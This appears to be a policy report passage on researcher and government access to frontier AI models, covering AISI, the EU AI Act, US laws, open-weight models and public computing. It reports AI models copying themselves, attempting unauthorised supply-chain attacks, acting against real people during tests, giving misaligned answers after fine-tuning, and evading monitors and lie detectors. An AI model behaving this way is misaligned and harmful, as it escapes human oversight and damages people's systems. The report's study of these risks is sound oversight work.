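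METR also restricts what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the highest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). A university department would find this hard to copy because its students share offices, give talks about unfinished work and often leave for jobs at rival companies.

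Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train a model to answer them, deliberately or not. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Arrangements like this should make it easier for each side to work with an organisation it doesn't fully trust, which could help newcomers most.

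Each team also takes up employees' time. Together with security, this is a good reason to admit only a few teams at once, but not a reason for the company to choose them. A company could set security requirements and a number of places, say ten a year, and let a research council or a panel of scientists pick from the groups that qualify. The company would still control how much it revealed, but it could no longer turn away a qualified critic.

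### What a university group can get today

In December 2026, a university group with a £450,000 public grant can buy as much ordinary use of commercial models as its budget allows, and may get some free. It can also study the internals of open-weight models. If it works on security or biology, it may qualify for a model with fewer restrictions. This access is enough for many projects, such as finding out whether trading agents collude or how a chatbot responds to a user who seems depressed.

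Getting into a frontier company is much harder for the group. The companies negotiated the embedded arrangements one at a time with organisations that already specialise in this work, several of which they had worked with before. The group could instead offer its method to one of these organisations. Transluce, for example, can use some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models during its six-week pilot. An academic with a promising test for deception might persuade Transluce to run it, though there would be little time to add it and the academic might never see the raw results.

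Outsiders could find even an invitation difficult to accept. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI screens them. A professor with classes to teach can't easily spend months in San Francisco, and a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the work takes a risk if the company can redact the evidence. A grant can pay for travel and a replacement teacher but can't give the student the right to publish, which a university would need to settle with the company before the project began.

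## Whether governments can secure access by agreement or by law

Government testers have more access to frontier companies than most academics do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". But it has no legal power to demand this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change that. This matters to outside researchers too, because a government can only share the access it has.

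### What AISI offers the companies

A company that lets AISI test a model gets skilled work for free. AISI's technical staff have priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

The AI Security Institute can also bring knowledge that companies lack. In 2024 it argued that state testers can draw on national security expertise. For example, a government tester might be able to find out which step in making a pathogen has defeated past terrorists, which a company's staff may not know.

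AISI isn't a regulator and can't fine a company or block a release, so a company takes little legal risk by showing it an unfinished model. By March 2026 AISI had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its parent department at the time, DSIT (2026). AISI signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Such memorandums usually record what both sides intend to do, and neither side can go to court if the other stops.

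### What the tests have found

DSIT's annual report credits the AI Security Institute (AISI) with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the same report, write that tests before release uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Safeguards varied enormously in strength. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as another's, though the two models came out only six months apart. The report also says that models' success rate at copying themselves to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

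Many of these findings didn't strictly need early access, since a skilled team with a subscription can look for weaknesses after release. Early access mainly gives the company time to fix a flaw before millions of people use the model. It also lets AISI examine things customers never see. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have attacked those monitors.

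The counts come from AISI and the department that ran it, and they are hard to interpret. "Dozens of vulnerabilities" could include trivial ones, and the total does not show how many the companies fixed. Outside researchers benefit mostly from AISI's methods. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. A university group can run the same tests as AISI, but only on models it already has access to.

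### The 17-day interruption

In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, warned that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced AI. By early September Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, as Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on wider access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

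On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

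The official's account is hard to reconcile with AISI's part in Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests. Either the policy was new or nobody had applied it to Britain before. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and writes that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The public therefore learned of both the request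 and its withdrawal from newspapers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models. AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the reversal.

A 17-day interruption can cover the whole pre-release testing period for several models. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. AISI kept working during the gap, and on 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a test after release can't help a company fix a flaw before the public gets the model.

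The White House's stated reason had nothing to do with AISI's conduct or its relations with the companies. The US government, which has far more power over the companies than Britain does, pressured them, and at least one complied. Anthropic had reason to take a request seriously. In June it had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). AISI's access therefore depends on goodwill in Washington as well as at the companies.

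However, a minister's lobbying restored access under the arrangement within three weeks of Politico's report. A court case would have taken much longer.

### The American centre

CAISSI, the US testing centre, also depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

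The White House then took a larger role in deciding who sees new models. In June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger a release before any such process existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described officials dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), by August the administration was completing a security review for closed models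 only and might never publish the details.

CAISI has been in a weak position to influence any of this. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. On 8 November the Associated Press (via ABC News) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

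Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge who is right. Congress began asking why in August. AISI and the American centre had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as recently as July.

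For a university group, losing these reports probably matters more than who supervises the staff. The group could never use the models that companies lent to the centre, but it could at least learn from the results.

### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to do so to check that the company is obeying the Act or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

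The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how well they work. Enforcement of EU technology law is often slow. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

Article 92 mainly helps official testers. A professor can't invoke it, although the Commission could appoint one as an expert. The Act also doesn't require a company to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission may first see a dangerous model when the public does.

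The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers outsiders more access. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent outside evaluators test them for severe risks, as well as doing their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security. It must also agree to protect confidential information and be free of the company's control. A university team could meet these conditions, although many departments would find the security requirement difficult.

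Signatories also agree that, after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules. This resembles the safe harbour that Shayne Longpre's group proposed, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted.

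The Code leaves companies plenty of room to do less. A company can skip outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators are entitled to "appropriate" access, which the Code defines only as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues try to make this concrete by matching each phrase to one of their three packages of access:

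- "Best practice" means the black-box package, which might be enough for a minor update.
- "The state of the art" means the grey-box package, which suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
- "More innovative" means the white-box package, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

The matching is their own proposal, and a company could argue that black-box access is enough for nearly everything. If regulators adopted the matching, an evaluator could at least ask why the company had refused a particular package.

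### American laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks. The law gives researchers documents to study and protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give anyone a right to test a model.

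The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a very capable model trained with less computing. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which could demand their code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The House bill to make the Commerce Department's testing centre permanent would mainly help official testers. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the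 current Congress ends, will lapse.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | What an independent researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | AISI's staff | Published findings and free testing software |
| CAISSI's agreements | CAISSI's staff | Very little since it stopped publishing |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Access only if appointed |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the company accepts as qualified | Possible access before and after release |
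| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Published safety plans, and some information about tests and incidents |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Department of Energy | Little, unless the department invites outsiders to take part |

### Would compulsion work better?

The first argument for requiring access by law is that AISI can test only what companies choose to share, so a reckless developer can avoid scrutiny by refusing. Under a law, cautious developers would no longer lose time to rivals who skip testing. An official tester could also publish harsh findings without worrying about losing access to future models. METR's experience suggests that companies sometimes tolerate criticism, but a law would protect testers even when companies don't.

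A legal requirement would also make access steadier, up to a point. Suppose Parliament had required companies to show AISI any model they planned to sell in Britain. When the White House made its request in September, Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to give AISI access. If the US had imposed a formal export ban, however, Anthropic couldn't have obeyed both governments and would probably have delayed the British release. Britain could have kept the untested model off its market, with some harm to its own businesses, but it couldn't have forced anyone to hand the model over.

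British ministers have not gone this far. In August, Sandle of Reuters described their approach as light-touch and closer to America's than to the EU's. In October, Narayan was preparing to say that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But as Butcher describes them, the legal changes Narayan planned to announce are about operators of critical infrastructure reporting AI-related security breaches, and would not give AISI access to models.

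Opponents of compulsion argue that a law would have to specify what companies must provide, and that companies' lawyers could then make sure they provided nothing else. AISI's staff currently learn about development methods that a statute might not mention. A company under investigation would probably stop telling them about problems it had only begun to understand. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is a discouraging precedent, because it created a right to data and platforms responded by providing ready-made, aggregated datasets.

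A law's details can also go out of date. If companies learn to train very capable models with less computing power, those models will fall below SB 53's threshold. Voluntary agreements are easier to revise. The American centre renegotiated two of its agreements within about two years.

A further objection is that the risk of a leak would grow with each government body given access. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and each could demand the same access. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. That weakens the companies' argument that models are safe as long as outsiders stay away, but it also leaves little room for extra risk.

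Official testing can cause harm even if nothing leaks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI has since changed its test security and published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack. A law that required testing by many less experienced bodies could cause more such incidents unless it also set standards for the testers.

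These objections apply most strongly to a law that tries to prescribe everything. A law could instead set a few minimum requirements, such as access to a model without safeguards and 20 working days to test it on the company's own servers. Companies would keep the weights and could still cooperate further voluntarily. Some would reduce access to the minimum, but even that would be more than AISI got for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

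### Passing access on to grant holders

Neither agreements nor laws help a university group much if access stops with officials. A government could try to share it in several ways.

Secondment is probably the easiest route to access. A researcher with a grant joins AISI for six months, passes its security checks and works on unreleased models as a member of staff. Governments have considered something similar among themselves, and in April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models and exchange experts. A seconded academic would need firm terms on publication, which AISI might have to negotiate with the company that developed the model. AISI could also take only a few people at a time, because someone there has to supervise each secondment.

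A secure facility could serve more researchers. Britain's Office for National Statistics already lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a controlled system, and its staff check the results before releasing them. AISI could run experiments in a similar way. A researcher would develop a test on an open-weight model and submit the code, AISI's engineers would run it on a company's closed model, and the researcher would receive the approved results. The company would have to trust AISI, but not each researcher.

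However, AISI can't share more access than it receives. A facility without white-box access could run behavioural tests but not most interpretability research. Running the facility would also take engineers away from AISI's own work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to avoid overstretching its technical staff and advise it not to become a research funder. A research council could choose the projects and pay for extra engineers, which would address part of their concern.

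Governments could also bargain for access as customers. Suppose a department plans to spend £50 million on a frontier company's models. It could require the company to open five access places to researchers whom a public panel selects. At £150,000 per place, the price in the invented programme described earlier, this would cost the company £750,000, or 1.5% of the contract. The company could hardly object to the cost, but it might still refuse for security reasons, and the department might need the models too much to give up the contract.

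Conditions on public computing would achieve less. Frontier companies mostly train models in data centres they own or rent, so they have little need for government supercomputers. The conditions would bind universities and smaller developers, whose models are usually easier to study anyway.

All of these routes need the company's consent, or a law that makes consent unnecessary. AISI could ask for a clause on outside researchers the next time it renews an agreement. Starting with a few projects and a few vetted people at British universities would be wise. In September the White House objected to British officials seeing new models before US agencies had, and it would probably object more strongly to foreign academics getting access.

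## Whether open-weight models and public computing can replace company access

A researcher can study an open-weight model by downloading the weights, renting computing power and hiring engineers to help run the experiments. This requires no agreement with a frontier company, no place at AISI and no new law, so output depends only on money and people. If open-weight models are close enough to closed ones, a government could pay for most of the safety research it wants without bargaining for access.

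### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding closed models that performed about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The shorter kind was a set of 70 hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for people with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind.

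In the longer tests, a model attacked a simulated company network on its own. One network has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would require about 20 hours from a human expert. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. In 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

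The gap has changed little since July. On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had matched Mythos 5 on three new networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights five months later, in November.

Other testers have found gaps of similar size, but they disagree about where open models are weakest. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at hacking. An earlier CAISI test found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The research group Epoch AI lists its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

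| Tester and date (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Average of the best since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September | Open-weight models as a group | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
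| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 5 |

On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's estimates suggest the opposite for open-weight models. The two used different tests and models, so both could be right. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may also make the gap larger in some abilities than in others, as The Decoder suggested about Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. None of these figures measures deception or resistance to oversight, so researchers studying those can't assume that an open-weight model is five months behind.

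When models improve quickly, an open-weight model only a few months behind can also be much less capable. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on a general index. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found it well below the newest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

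Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and more likely six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

All of these estimates compare models that companies have released. Suppose a company's staff use a new model for three months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the release. Outsiders who rely on open weights are then eight months behind the staff.

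### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Open weights are enough for most interpretability research. AISI's Model Transparency team does some of its work on open-weight models, even though AISI has better access to closed models than any university. Open weights also stay the same throughout a study, because nobody else can alter a university's copy.

Researchers can also retrain an open-weight model however they like, for example to plant a flaw in it, as in the studies of sandbagging and secret loyalties.

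In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offered people doing safety research on open-weight models grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several experiments that depend on retraining. In one, researchers would train a model in skills that mostly help defenders, such as detecting intrusions, then measure how much it improved at both defence and attack. In another, they would remove hazardous documents from a model's training data, then retrain the model to see how easily the dangerous ability came back, because if a little retraining restores the ability, the model had only learned to suppress it.

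Outsiders can't use an open-weight model to find out how well a frontier company's classifiers and monitors work, or to reconstruct how the company trained its model. A danger that first appears in the newest closed system also won't show up in an open model that only matches last spring's closed systems. For example, a study of a model equal to OpenAI's earlier versions would have underestimated how often GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations.

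### Do the findings carry over?

One of the clearest comparisons between open-weight and closed models comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant had not mentioned to the user, then asked them questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o, a closed model, gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. It had given none before the fine-tuning. An open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did so about 5% of the time after the same training.

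A researcher with only the Qwen model would have discovered emergent misalignment but underestimated it in GPT-4o by a factor of about four. Running the experiment on GPT-4o needed no special permission, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning of the model to ordinary customers. No similar service gives outsiders access to a closed model's internal activity, so they can't compare open and closed models on findings that depend on it.

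Detection methods may carry over less well than effects, since the AuditBench tools had trouble with harder models. Researchers can get some warning by repeating a study on models of several sizes. If a lie detector gets steadily worse as the models grow, it will probably do badly on a frontier model. Equal performance at every size is encouraging, but the detector could still fail on a larger model or one trained differently.

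### The cost of one experiment

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a lie detector that works on small models also works on a very large one, and whether the large model can learn to evade it. The group chooses a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Most AI models run on chips called GPUs, and the NVIDIA H100, a GPU common in university computing centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The group would need 35 H100s just to hold the weights, and would probably use 40 to leave room for the calculations.

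In the table, the $3 hourly price of renting an H100 and the length of each step are assumptions. The $46 is AISI's estimate for a run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2, which stands in for the larger model.

| Step | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 long tests of the original model through a commercial service | 200 runs at $46 | $9,200 |
| One week of retraining on 80 GPUs | 13,440 GPU-hours at $3 | $40,320 |
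| 30 days of recording internal activity and testing the detector on 40 GPUs | 28,800 GPU-hours at $3 | $86,400 |
| Total | | $135,920 |

This is about £101,000, or 23% of an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000. Two researchers for a year, at £120,000 each including overheads, would bring the total to £341,000. If GPUs cost twice as much, the total would be about £436,000, still just within the average grant. Either total would be too much for AISI's Challenge Fund, which pays at most £200,000.

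Studies that only test a model's behaviour are much cheaper. At AISI's prices, the 200 tests would cost $238 on DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $17,000 on the closed Claude Opus 4.6. A group that doesn't need a very large model can also save most of the rental cost. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

A well-funded group can afford the computing needed to work on the largest open models, but it may have more trouble finding an engineer who can keep a model running across 40 GPUs.

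### Public computing in the United States

Researchers with smaller grants can apply for free computing. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers to government-funded supercomputers and to services that companies donate. The NSF, which leads NAIRR, says it had supported over 800 projects by September 2026.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026) lists what users could get. The five government-funded systems with H100s or similar chips had 1,360 of these chips in total, including 608 in the largest system, Vista in Texas. Companies offered cloud computing and access to models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Amazon, Google and NVIDIA had paused their cloud offers. NVIDIA had been providing at least four servers for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific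 Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours, more than half of what the lie-detector experiment needs.

Researchers at universities or nonprofits in the United States apply with a proposal of up to three pages, which is shorter than most grant applications. Reviewers assess proposals about once a month, and successful applicants hear within three months. They must use the computing within 12 months and make their results openly available. The programme's priorities include interpretability, security and trust. A team that has never used such machines can get a trial of up to three months, and reviewers decide on those requests within two weeks.

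Safety researchers have used NAIRR. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their work looked normal (NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*). But safety researchers share the machines with people who study crop pests and cancer treatment. If all 1,360 advanced GPUs ran nonstop for a year and did nothing else, they could complete about 280 experiments like the one above. Few safety groups could expect an allocation of that size. Sourwine, a reporter at the Center for Digital Education, found that a scarcity of GPUs limits experienced users and beginners alike.

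Some users also get help from engineers. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center says the NSF gave it extra money in June 2025 to assign a specialist and a support team to each of 30 NAIRR projects. Such help may be as useful as the computing itself to a group that knows a lot about AI safety but little about supercomputers.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September the NSF announced a permanent operations centre in San Diego, with $35 million over five years, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). That $7 million a year pays for coordination, training and support, so it won't by itself add many GPUs.

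The bill to make NAIRR permanent would give it a basis in law, which a future NSF director could not simply undo. In June the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was also working on a broader draft that would combine the bill with safety rules for frontier models and limits on state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Combining them could attract more supporters or draw NAIRR into a fight over state laws. Senators from both parties have introduced their own version, under which the NSF would choose an outside organisation to run NAIRR. Researchers would also get facilities, built with the government's standards institute, for testing AI systems (ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*). Both bills have until 3 January to pass.

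### Running experiments remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University, runs open-weight models on shared machines so that researchers don't have to host large models themselves. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which parts of the model to read or change, sends it over the internet and gets back the results. Many people can use the same copy of a model, so a researcher who wants to study one layer for an afternoon doesn't have to rent 40 GPUs.

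The Fabric runs on DeltaAI, an Illinois system with 456 H100s, and is open to American researchers. It suits interpretability better than heavy retraining, because each retrained version takes up additional memory. It also demonstrates much of the technology a frontier company would need to offer structured access to a closed model, though the company would have to add security checks.

### Britain and Europe

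British researchers can apply for free computing time on the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips of the same generation as the H100, about four times as many as the American systems above have combined. A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, uses Intel chips, so teams whose software was written for NVIDIA chips may have extra work to do. The Alignment Project also offers cloud computing, which gives British safety groups at least two ways to run a large open-weight model for free.

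The European Union pools supercomputers through EuroHPC and has set up "AI Factories" around them, which offer companies and researchers technical support as well as computing. One of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. Safety groups compete with climate scientists, start-ups and other users for time on all of these machines.

Thinking Machines' credits are smaller, but applicants face less competition from other sciences. The $50,000 maximum would cover the retraining in the hypothetical experiment if Tinker cost about as much as renting GPUs. The group would still need about $86,400 of computing to study the model's internals.

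### Dependence on whoever releases the weights

Researchers can use open weights without a company's permission, but they depend on companies to keep releasing them. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 152. The highest-scoring American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had 141. This 11-point gap is larger than the average gap between the best open and closed models, which is eight points. A university that couldn't use Chinese models, because of a funder's rules or a new law, would therefore fall much further behind the best closed models.

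Companies can also stop releasing their models' weights. Meta's Llama models made much of the earlier research possible, but Epoch AI lists the company's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. It lists some of Alibaba's Qwen models the same way. In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A two-week delay does not harm research, but a company that considered its next model more dangerous might not release it at all.

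Nobody can take back a model that researchers have already downloaded, while access to closed models has proved less reliable. In June, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If every company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, research on existing models could continue for years, though it would become less and less relevant to the newest systems.

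A government worried about depending on China could fund its own open-weight models or encourage domestic companies to release theirs. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a recent American example. But training a model near the frontier costs far more than any safety grant, so this makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to support research.

### The risk of misuse

Criminals can download the same weights as researchers. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The company behind a closed model can spot such requests and ban the user,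 but anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and run it in private.

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they release it. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. It might have been better at hacking without the cuts, but they clearly did not make it safe. Thinking Machines wants to fund research on better ways to filter data and build safeguards that survive retraining, among other subjects. Researchers can only test these methods properly on models they can retrain.

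Defenders benefit from open weights too. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack by AI agents in July. A safety researcher who downloads a model that is already public adds almost no danger. The harder decision is whether a government should encourage companies to release more powerful models for research. Older models are often good enough for developing methods, so research is a weak reason to release the most capable ones. For checks on frontier models, a service like the National Deep Inference Fabric could let researchers study a model's internals without letting anyone download it, but the company would have to agree to take part.
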